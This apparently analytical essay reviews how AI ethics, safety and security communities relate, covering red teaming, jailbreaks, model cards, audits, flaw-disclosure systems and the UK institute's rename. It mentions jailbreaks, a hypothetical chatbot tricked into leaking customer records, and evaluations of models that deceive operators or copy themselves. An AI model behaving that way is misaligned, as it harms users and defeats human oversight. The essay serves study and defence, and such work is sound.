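"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), by Deborah Raji and three colleagues, is an example of radical confrontation. They argue that worries about losing control of AI presume that it works, when deployed systems often don't. An ethics paper counts as disengaged if it examines how developers train chatbots on human preferences but never mentions what safety researchers think about this. In compartmentalised coexistence, a safety researcher might present discrimination and loss of control as connected risks without discussing what ethics researchers have argued about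 either. Kush Varshney's "Decolonial AI Alignment" (2024) is an example of critical bridging. It examines who can afford access to alignment, a safety problem, and whose knowledge alignment leaves out.

The 95.4% of papers that are disengaged do not by themselves show a deep divide, because the study gives no comparable figure for other pairs of fields, such as cryptography and network security. Most papers in any field solve a particular problem and never discuss the neighbouring field. The study may also have undercounted the three rarer modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked every paper that the model had put in one of them, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 that it had labelled disengaged. Even if all 100 were correct, as many as 3% of the rest could be misclassified. That would be about 100 papers, while the study found only 163 in the three rarer modes together.

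The scores are hard to assign. At first the researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the model's, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the new figures no longer measure independent agreement.

About 40% of safety papers refer to ethics research, compared with 25% of ethics papers that refer to safety research. Ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, which fits Häggström's observation that nearly all the demands to step back came from the ethics side. Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to mention the other field's concerns alongside their own without discussing its positions.

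Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss values and have so far largely left out engineering. Around 31% of the bridging and confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. No bridging or confrontation paper deals with robustness against attacks and unusual inputs, which is the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

These 163 papers also seem to contain surprisingly little disagreement. When a language model recorded their stance on each risk or remedy, only 1.36% of 1,254 entries contested it. This probably understates the conflict, because one of the model's categories was "Critical examination of AI concepts and narratives". A paper that attacks talk of extinction could be recorded as endorsing that criticism instead of contesting the risk.

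### Bridging problems before communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, but want to start with shared problems. For example, people who disagree about longtermism can still work out together whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. They leave aside how to reconcile the communities and their philosophies, because that would require extensive sociological research.

Benchmarks are the largest opening they identify, because researchers on both sides doubt that current tests establish as much as people think. They quote a complaint from ethics that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure, and a finding from safety that a tool for detecting whether a model believes a sentence may merely detect the word "not". They also propose studying how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other, and what happens when many AI systems that are individually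 safe fail together. Only six of the 163 papers address that last question.

This resembles Stix and Maas's idea of agreeing on policies without agreeing on principles, and it has a similar weakness. An explanation that helps a rejected borrower may be useless to someone looking for deception inside a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present bridging as only "one viable" path. They accept that bridging could sometimes dilute regulation, in which case confrontation may be more useful.

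### How wide is "safety"?

The study sorts every paper into ethics or safety, so its result depends on what those words cover. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has widened considerably. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children. It came to include milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new kinds of behaviour such as cyberbullying, which he calls horizontal creep.

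Their baseline is safety engineering, where a safe system is usually one that poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. In AI, the word "safety" has expanded to cover milder harms, moving from severe psychological injury to low mood and emotional dependence on chatbots. It has also expanded to cover different kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk. A safety engineer would therefore see the central concerns of both AI ethics and AI safety as recent additions to the term.

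The argument that "AI safety" has widened works better for injustice than for extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that people have used the phrase to mean preventing catastrophe for as long as it has existed, so existential risk was not a later addition. Two professions used the word "safety" differently. In an earlier review, "AI safety for everyone" (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had made nearly the opposite complaint, that attention to existential risk had perhaps overshadowed decades of engineering work on reliable systems.

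Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the widening is good. One benefit they see is that if "safety" could mean many things, a developer writing a safety case, the structured argument engineers use to justify calling a system safe enough, has to state which harms it covers, and for whom. But they also quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who said after the Bletchley summit that safety now included "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to handle discrimination as well. A vague word also makes it easier for a company to present a generally more capable model as a safer one, which is called "safetywashing".

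### The case for one wide field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broad definition of "safety" that explains what unites existing safety research and helps reduce harm. They think a definition limited to catastrophe wouldn't explain what unites the research, because most technical work on robustness or interpretability has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such text. A definition limited to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

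For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they would prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harms, and the third considers only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm because it rules nothing out in advance. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that work on bias and work on catastrophe should appear in the same venues.

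This argument doesn't show that communities with a shared aim should share an organisation. All doctors want to reduce illness, but cardiologists and psychiatrists have their own journals, and patients are probably better off for it. Ranking projects "on their merits" also requires some agreement about how likely catastrophe is, which is much of what the communities disagree about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic harms would not rank above other work, but a safety researcher applying the same rule might expect that it would.

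Even their wide definition leaves out the parts of AI ethics that concern who may legitimately hold power, justice for people AI has already harmed, and transparency as something people are owed for its own sake.

### Are there two camps?

*Views on AI aren't binary*, by Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas, rejects the division into two camps. In the stereotype, one side cares about present injustice, sees social causes and dismisses AI's progress as hype, while the other cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the hype. Bristow and his co-authors acknowledge real differences, above all over how likely AI is to escape human control. But many people combine views from both sides. Someone may think that AI is advancing fast, that a few companies hold too much power and that extinction is unlikely. Security professionals, open-source developers and people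 outside rich countries don't fit either stereotype, and both the left and the right include people who fear uncontrollable AI.

They worry that the stereotype will come true. When people sort themselves into two groups that disagree about everything, each side loses its "surprising validators", people who sometimes side with the opponents and can explain them to their own group. They list disputed questions and present several rival maps of opinion, but don't measure how people's answers correlate, which a survey could do. If a researcher's answer about extinction predicted most of their other answers, the two-camp picture would be roughly right.

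Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data cannot settle this, because they assumed two fields and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and is the most likely middle ground. Only 32 of their papers are confrontational, so the feud reported in newspapers is rare in research papers. But Roytburg and Miller found that most researchers write with people from their own side. "Two camps" therefore seems to describe who works with whom fairly well, but not what people believe.

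### Integration or annexation?

The wider meaning of "safety" can be read as integration. If bias is a safety problem, a fairness researcher can apply for safety grants and speak at safety conferences, and an engineer has to consider discrimination before calling a product safe. Two findings fit this reading. Safety papers have moved towards ethics papers, and they bridge the two fields somewhat more often than ethics papers do.

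The widening of "safety" to include ethics can also be read as annexation. Safety has far more money than ethics, so whoever defines the word influences which parts of ethics get funded. Measuring bias in a model fits easily into a safety team's work. A company that merged its safety and ethics teams could quietly drop questions that don't fit easily, such as whether an employer should use the model at all. Fearnley and Habli describe the widening as partly "a tool in ongoing struggles over resources". Safety engineers could make the same complaint about the people who worry about extinction, who took over a word that engineers had used for decades.

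The papers fit annexation slightly better than integration, because safety researchers have adopted topics from ethics more readily than its methods. They now write about discrimination, but they rarely ask the people affected to help decide what a system should do. The evidence is thin, with only 48 safety papers in compartmentalised coexistence and 38 in critical bridging. Better evidence would come from organisations that have merged their ethics and safety teams. If former ethics staff still choose some of the projects and can recommend against building a product, the merger is integration.

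## Red teaming, audits and model documentation: practices that moved between communities

AI companies now hire red teams to attack their own models, pay outsiders who report flaws, and publish long documents about each release. The first two practices came from computer security and the third from AI ethics. The practices changed as they moved, and some of the sharpest criticism of the results comes from the communities that developed the originals.

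### Accidents and attackers

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent. A safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm, even in unusual conditions, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks. They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob recalculates and compares. The checksum catches accidental changes, but an attacker, Eve, can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against this, Alice needs a code that depends on a key known only to her and Bob.

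In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) define safety work as protecting the world from the system and security work as protecting the system from attackers. These definitions usually agree with Lin and colleagues' test, which is based on intent, but the two differ when a fraudster asks a chatbot for persuasive letters and it writes them. Lin and colleagues would call this a security problem because the intent is hostile. Under Qi, Huang and colleagues' definitions it is a safety problem, because nobody has tampered with the chatbot and the people who need protection are the fraudster's victims.

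The distinction between accidents and attacks affects how people measure risk. Someone worried about accidents can collect many cases and estimate how often a system fails. Attackers look for the weakest point, so a fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses may work for them every time. Security specialists therefore prefer to judge a system by its worst case.

Qi and colleagues use this to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Sceptics say jailbroken models give bomb-making advice that is too crude to matter. A security researcher can agree and still count the broken safeguard as a failure, because later models will have more dangerous knowledge and rely on the same kind of safeguard. But a safeguard that fails against attackers may still prevent most accidental harm.

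Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long treated safety and security separately. Qi and colleagues worry that academics who call for "AI safety" rules may mean them to cover attacks, while officials used to the older distinction leave attacks out. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. In February 2025, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported that experts agreed on what AI security means but not on what AI safety means.

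### A leak from a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an electricity company's chatbot can look up customer records, and a user tricks it into listing the addresses of customers who asked for their bills in Kurdish. The AI safety, ethics and security communities would each see this as their own kind of problem.

| | Security | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | An attacker broke the confidentiality of the records. | The model ignored a limit that its designers meant it to respect. | The company exposed a minority to harassment, using data it may not have needed. |
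| What should one measure? | Whether a determined attacker can get any record, and at what cost | How often the model reveals records in ordinary and unusual conversations | Whether leaks are more frequent or more harmful for some groups |
| How should one fix it? | Let the chatbot open only the record of the customer who has logged in. | Train the model to refuse, monitor it, and have staff approve unusual requests. | Delete unnecessary data, compensate the people affected, and consult them about changes. |

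The measurements can lead to different verdicts on the same test. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 conversations, 500 are about Kurdish-speaking customers. The model leaks a record in 10 of those 500 and in 10 of the other 9,500, so the overall rate is 0.2%. A safety researcher might be pleased if the rate had been 2% before retraining. An ethics researcher would point out that the model leaks Kurdish speakers' records about 19 times as often as other people's. A security specialist would consider even one leak serious, because an attacker can repeat whatever worked.

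Restricting the chatbot's access would help most, because a model can't reveal records it can't access. Richard Harang of NVIDIA, whose team has helped secure dozens of such applications, made a related complaint in a talk abstract reproduced in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*. He wrote that most security research on language models focuses on social harms or the model alone, and less on the confidentiality of the whole application, where he finds most of the risk that a company can't transfer to others.

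But restricted access doesn't settle whether the company should keep a list of Kurdish speakers at all. Deleting the list would protect them from the next leak, but it would also prevent the company from checking whether the chatbot serves them worse than other customers. Lin and colleagues mention another conflict, that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair for ordinary users.

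### Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) begins its history of red teaming with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the American government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators act as attackers against its classified systems.

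*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which helped bring red teaming to AI, describes it as "a common tool in cybersecurity and military practice". In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues recommended that AI developers run red-teaming exercises and share their methods. They noted that few developers knew much about threat modelling or adversarial machine learning.

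AI companies then changed what a red team does. In computer security, a red team tries to get into an organisation's systems, sometimes by tricking its staff or entering its buildings, whereas in AI it mostly types prompts and looks for harmful answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the part of the industry that deals with abuse on online platforms. Red teams now also looked for hateful and biased answers, which are a concern of the ethics community.

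This combination reached the public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas. Sven Cattell, who had founded the conference's AI Village, organised the Generative Red Team there with Austin Carson, who ran the nonprofit SeedAI, and Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethicist who had founded Humane Intelligence. Their paper *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team* lists seven companies that supplied models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. More than 2,000 volunteers took part, some of them children or people who had never programmed. Gillespie and colleagues think the event showed that a public exercise can attract a wider range of people than most company teams do. Chowdhury considers that range essential when testing for harms related to race, gender or class.

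A year later, Cattell said his own event was misnamed. In *"Secure AI" is 20 years old* (2024), a keynote at another security conference, BSides Las Vegas, he argued that testing a model for bias isn't red teaming because there is no adversary. On a strict definition, he is right. A job applicant ranked low because of her dialect hasn't attacked anyone, and a company can measure that bias without acting as an adversary.

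Majumdar and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that AI companies have made red teaming too narrow. They regard it as an exercise in critical thinking, in which participants ask what could make a plan fail. They think a proper red team would start before anyone builds the model, and would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and how the system might affect different groups. Ethics researchers ask much the same questions, so red teaming's older purpose of questioning plans suits them better than Cattell's definition implies.

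### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The organisers often described their goals vaguely. Participants with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, which left more complex risks untested. The organisers published examples of their findings in only half of the cases, though Anthropic once released all 38,961 attacks from its crowdworkers. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater". They listed questions for organisers, such as which version of the model the team will test, who is on the team and who must act on the findings.

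Other critics look at what companies gain from red teaming. Gillespie and colleagues, all from Microsoft Research, point out that it reassures governments and investors, while outsiders know little about whose idea of harm the testers use. They also fear that testers will suffer psychologically, as social media moderators did. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that practices such as red teaming made companies' safety claims acceptable, even though the underlying tools can't deliver the guarantees people want.

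DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report by the hacker conference and the University of Chicago on the 2024 meeting, has a chapter called "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Its main objection is that "a collection of great hacks" hasn't made systems secure. It argues that developers who patch each hole after someone finds it will always be behind, so they should first define what a system may and may not do, then design and test it accordingly.

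*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a Microsoft team that imitates realistic attacks on complete products and looks for both safety and security problems. This answers the objection that red teams only test bare models, at least at Microsoft, though the paper is the company's account of its own work. Stronger evidence would come from checking whether products that went through thorough red teaming had fewer serious flaws after release than products that did not.

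The criticism that red teaming is theatre is fairer when applied to the publicity than to the testing itself. If a tester finds a flaw and an engineer repairs it, users benefit, even if the press release exaggerates. The harshest critics want to keep red teaming as one method among several. Some organisers have also listened to the criticism. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found DEF CON's second Generative Red Team "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

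One problem for testers in 2026 is a lack of time. In July, some told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testing can also be dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face that month happened during a safety test.

### Model cards

Model cards came from the ethics community. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and others, proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, so that potential users could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposed card has nine sections. One lists factors that might affect performance, such as age or skin type, and another gives separate results for each factor and for combinations of factors. Such results would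 have shown buyers the accuracy gap that *Gender Shades* uncovered.

Data about groups can expose individuals, as with the Kurdish-speaking customers. Mitchell and colleagues also saw this problem and suggested using privacy techniques that let researchers compare groups without identifying anyone.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found that developers still documented bias more than safety. They cited model cards and suggested that such documents also advertise rewards for finding problems the documents had missed. Frontier laboratories now publish much longer "system cards", which also report on abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon.

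Since then, developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, for coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data workers and moderators. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias more thoroughly. But only developers know where their data came from or what they paid their moderators, and they said in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

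This supports the criticism that the cards have lost their focus on affected groups, but it doesn't show that safety results displaced the bias results. Reuel and colleagues left out joint tests with groups such as METR and Apollo Research because those tests covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Testing for displacement would require counting both kinds of result in the same developers' cards over several years. The interviews suggest a simpler explanation, which is that companies report what others require them to report.

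A chatbot is much harder to describe than a smile detector. The detector has one task, so anyone with labelled photographs can count its errors for each group. A chatbot writes essays, code and medical advice, and may answer the same question differently each time. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) treats this difficulty as a reason for stricter documentation. It proposes "Fairness Cards", which would require the results for each group that model cards only recommended. Developers would also have to disclose the prompts and settings they used, how much the results varied between runs and when the model refused to answer.

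### Audits

No AI community invented auditing. Accountants and airline inspectors were checking organisations against rules long before anyone audited an algorithm. Ethics researchers brought the practice to AI. *Gender Shades* was in effect an outside audit of three companies, and Raji and colleagues later designed a process for auditors who work inside a company, drawing on lessons from other industries.

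Brundage and colleagues cited Raji's work when they proposed that independent auditors check companies' claims about safety and security as well as fairness and privacy. Such an auditor could see confidential material and tell the public whether a claim was true. The following year, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) made a similar proposal and pointed to other industries that already used independent auditors. The citation of Raji is good evidence that the idea passed from ethics to safety. But safety researchers could have found auditing in finance or aviation on their own, so the case for a transfer is weaker than it is for model cards.

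*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in companies, describes the boundaries between red teaming, algorithm audits and content moderation as increasingly blurred. This may be convenient for a company, since one team can do all three. But it matters to the public which one took place, because an auditor checks a system against a stated rule and can declare that it failed, whereas a red team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place.

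### From vulnerabilities to flaws

When security researchers find a security flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker and allow time for a fix before publishing. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, has a 30-year history according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). A shared catalogue of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), followed in 1999. Many companies also pay people for reporting flaws, through programs called "bug bounties". Security researchers have long argued against the idea that hiding how a system works will protect it, and Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply those arguments to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*.

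Brundage and colleagues, who credited the security industry with the idea of bounties, wanted AI companies to pay for reports of bias and safety problems too. Outsiders were already finding such problems. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, had discovered racial bias in software that affected millions of patients. But people without a university post or a newspaper column had no formal way to report what they noticed, so they complained on social media. A bounty program would give them a way to report problems and a reason to do so. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that the comparison with software was imperfect, since a developer might have no ready fix for a biased model. They thought a report could still be worth paying for, because users could at least learn of the fault.

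The standard of proof also had to change. One working example is enough to prove that a program has a security hole, but no model is right every time, so one offensive answer from a chatbot proves little. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village therefore asked participants in the 2024 exercise for enough examples to demonstrate a tendency. The model's maker accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts helped to settle disputes. Nearly 500 people took part, and 48 of them shared $7,850, an average of about $160 each. The top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

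Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reported that DEF CON's organisers want a permanent system modelled on CVE. Cattell thinks this requires better model cards. He writes in DEF CON Franklin's report that most cards don't explain what a model is supposed to do, and without that explanation nobody can say whether a particular answer is a flaw. His plan would combine a CVE-style system, which comes from security, with model cards, which come from ethics.

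*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of disclosure in 2026. It defines a "flaw" as any condition that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm. The researchers compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI companies, bounty platforms and government agencies. They found that many AI researchers didn't know where to send a report. If a flaw affected several companies' models, the person reporting it had to fill in a different form for each company. OpenAI's bounty form had 7 fields, while the form from MITRE, the organisation that runs CVE, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

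Their comparison also suggests that companies treat security reports better than reports of other harms. The main programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI covered vulnerabilities. OpenAI had a separate form for harmful content, but unlike the company's bounty programme, it offered no route to public disclosure and no coordination with other organisations. Someone who finds that a chatbot insults Kurdish speakers may therefore have fewer options than someone who gets it to reveal those speakers' addresses.

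Longpre and colleagues built a single form to reduce these differences. It accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several companies and databases. They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT, a long-established centre for handling software vulnerabilities. It is still unknown whether companies will fix more flaws as a result. Disclosure has kept its basic purpose in the move to AI, which is to let an outsider who finds a fault tell someone who can act on it. Individual researchers also increasingly work across the communities. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, for instance, is a lead author of both FLARE-AI and the study of social-impact reporting.

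### The complaint that safety researchers rediscover known work

People who credit security for the term "red teaming" have not always read its literature. In his BSides Las Vegas keynote, Cattell complained that a new wave of "AI red teamers" doesn't know the field's history, although some teams have managed AI risks for over a decade. Majumdar and colleagues urge AI red teams to use what security professionals have learned about testing, monitoring and responding to incidents. Biggio and Roli made the same complaint in 2017 about newcomers who discovered adversarial machine learning after 2014.

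Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gave alignment researchers a more specific warning in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years on the narrow problem of stopping tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier, and had made very limited progress. He thought alignment researchers faced a harder problem, because anyone can check whether a classifier has mislabelled a cat, but nobody has a formula for whether a model will ever explain how to build a bomb. They could end up with many proposed defences and no reliable way to tell which ones work. He advised them to choose problems that don't require solving his first, and asked them to "please learn from our mistakes".

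Some safety researchers have taken such advice. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares AI safety with cybersecurity in six cases and concludes that understanding cybersecurity better would greatly help in creating new safety techniques.

Security professionals also came late to AI. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, written by someone who runs a course on AI security, says that in 2020 effective altruists didn't count the subject as part of AI safety. Most cybersecurity people the writer knew doubted that AI would change their field much. Cattell believes that the wider security community still doesn't understand AI security. He argues that its members expect to fix a vulnerability permanently, whereas the realistic aim with a language model is to make each break difficult and short-lived.

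## The British AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

In November 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable AI models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that its staff would not focus on bias. Readers can compare ministers' written descriptions of the institute's task before and after the change to see what the safety, ethics and security communities each gained or lost.

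### The remit in 2023

The institute originated in a meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound consequences for government, jobs and national security. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he wanted the institute to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

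In its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four "evaluation priorities":

- *Dual-use capabilities.* Could a model help someone carry out cyberattacks, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign?
- *Societal impacts.* Does it produce biased answers, add to systemic discrimination, invade privacy, manipulate people or damage democracy?
- *System safety and security.* How easily can people break its safeguards or get hold of the model itself?
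- *Loss of control.* Can it deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene?

The ethics community could recognise the second priority as its own. The government planned for this work to build on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how data and AI affect society. It also suggested that the AI Safety Institute's staff might develop ways to search training data for bias, and repeated this example in the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The new institute's remit covered both safety and security from the start.

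The government had put bias on the institute's list of things to test, but it was already less committed to that work than the list suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* shows that the organisers of the Bletchley summit, where Sunak announced the institute, had left the subject mostly to others.

### The announcement in Munich and the objections

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new criminal misuse team in the institute, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom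 of speech". Bias had been one of the subjects for evaluation in 2023, but freedom of speech had not.

In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the new name fitted the priorities the team had always had. Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that an AI system is trustworthy.

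In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through this body, and it was unclear whether there was still a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the most powerful internet platforms would be left to decide what data AI models learn from.

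A government spokesperson replied in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". This is wrong about the 2023 plan, which lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination under the heading "Evaluation priorities". It may be closer to the truth about how staff spent their time, since the plan lists likely evaluations but doesn't show how many the Institute carried out.

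Kyle also said in his Munich speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that the institute's scientists were not politicians and did not decide what counts as bias. He is partly right, because somebody has to judge which differences between groups are unfair, and voters can't remove a government scientist who judges badly. But Buolamwini and Gebru could measure a program's errors for each group without deciding how large a gap the law should allow. The institute already divides the work this way for other dangers, since its scientists test what a model can do and leave decisions about regulation to ministers.

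Birtwistle also mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the Dutch case, tax officials used software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. The case is a good example of what a focus on security can miss, because the state's own officials caused the harm and security specialists usually regard the state as something to defend. It is a weaker argument for keeping bias in this institute's remit, because the institute was always meant to study the most advanced AI and would probably never have examined a tax office's fraud software.

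The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the renamed institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models, which have their own security weaknesses.

Criticism also came from the safety side. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator and ignore systems that fail by themselves. It compared this to worrying about who is flying a plane but never inspecting the plane. All the examples in the press release involved criminals or attackers, which gave some grounds for this fear. But Kyle had said in Munich that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would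 be "catastrophic". He also told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves".

### Who deals with bias now

The Fairness Innovation Challenge could hardly replace what the institute had planned. The government launched it in October 2023, before founding the institute, with up to £400,000 for projects on bias. The institute's funding is £66 million a year, according to its page, or 165 times as much. The challenge also funded ways to reduce bias in particular uses of AI, whereas the institute gets access to frontier models before their release.

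AI assurance lasted longer as a policy. In May 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that the government was developing an assurance industry, which he named alongside the institute and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Baroness Lloyd had explained this kind of regulation in October 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems, under laws that include data protection and equality legislation.

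There is a good case for that approach, because whether a chatbot discriminates against job applicants depends partly on what an employer asks it to do, and a test before release can't cover every employer's instructions. But an applicant can use equality law only if she suspects that the software ranked her unfairly, and she seldom sees how it ranked anyone else. Tests by a public body with access to the model could give her and the regulator some evidence to start from.

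In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, while online safety and misinformation went to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The fact sheet names no department to take over AI assurance or work on bias in AI. That work may have continued, but the department that Kyle told Parliament would deal with bias no longer exists.

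Ministers, rather than the AI Security Institute, have acted on other present harms. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. Neither deals with the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about bias, though the first covers a harm that ethics researchers have long wanted governments to address.

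### What the institute did under its new name

The institute's later research agenda and description of its work show which subjects from 2023 survived.

| Subject | Founding paper, 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks and weapons | Included | Included |
| Weak safeguards | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included, with a large fund for alignment research |
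| Manipulation and persuasion | Included under "societal impacts" | Included as "human influence" |
| Effects on society and institutions | Included under "societal impacts" | Included in part as "societal resilience" |
| Fraud and sexual abuse images | Cybercrime only | Included, with a new team |
| Bias and discrimination | Included under "societal impacts" | Outside the institute's focus |
| Privacy harms | Included under "societal impacts" | Absent from the main research areas |

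Safety researchers have the most reason to be satisfied. The institute's alignment team, which studies AI systems that pursue harmful courses of action outside human control, explained its plans on LessWrong, one of the safety community's forums. It wrote that no known technical remedy would be reliable for systems beyond AGI. The team planned to sketch an argument that such a system is safe, find the gaps, and turn them into precise problems for researchers in established fields such as theoretical computer science.

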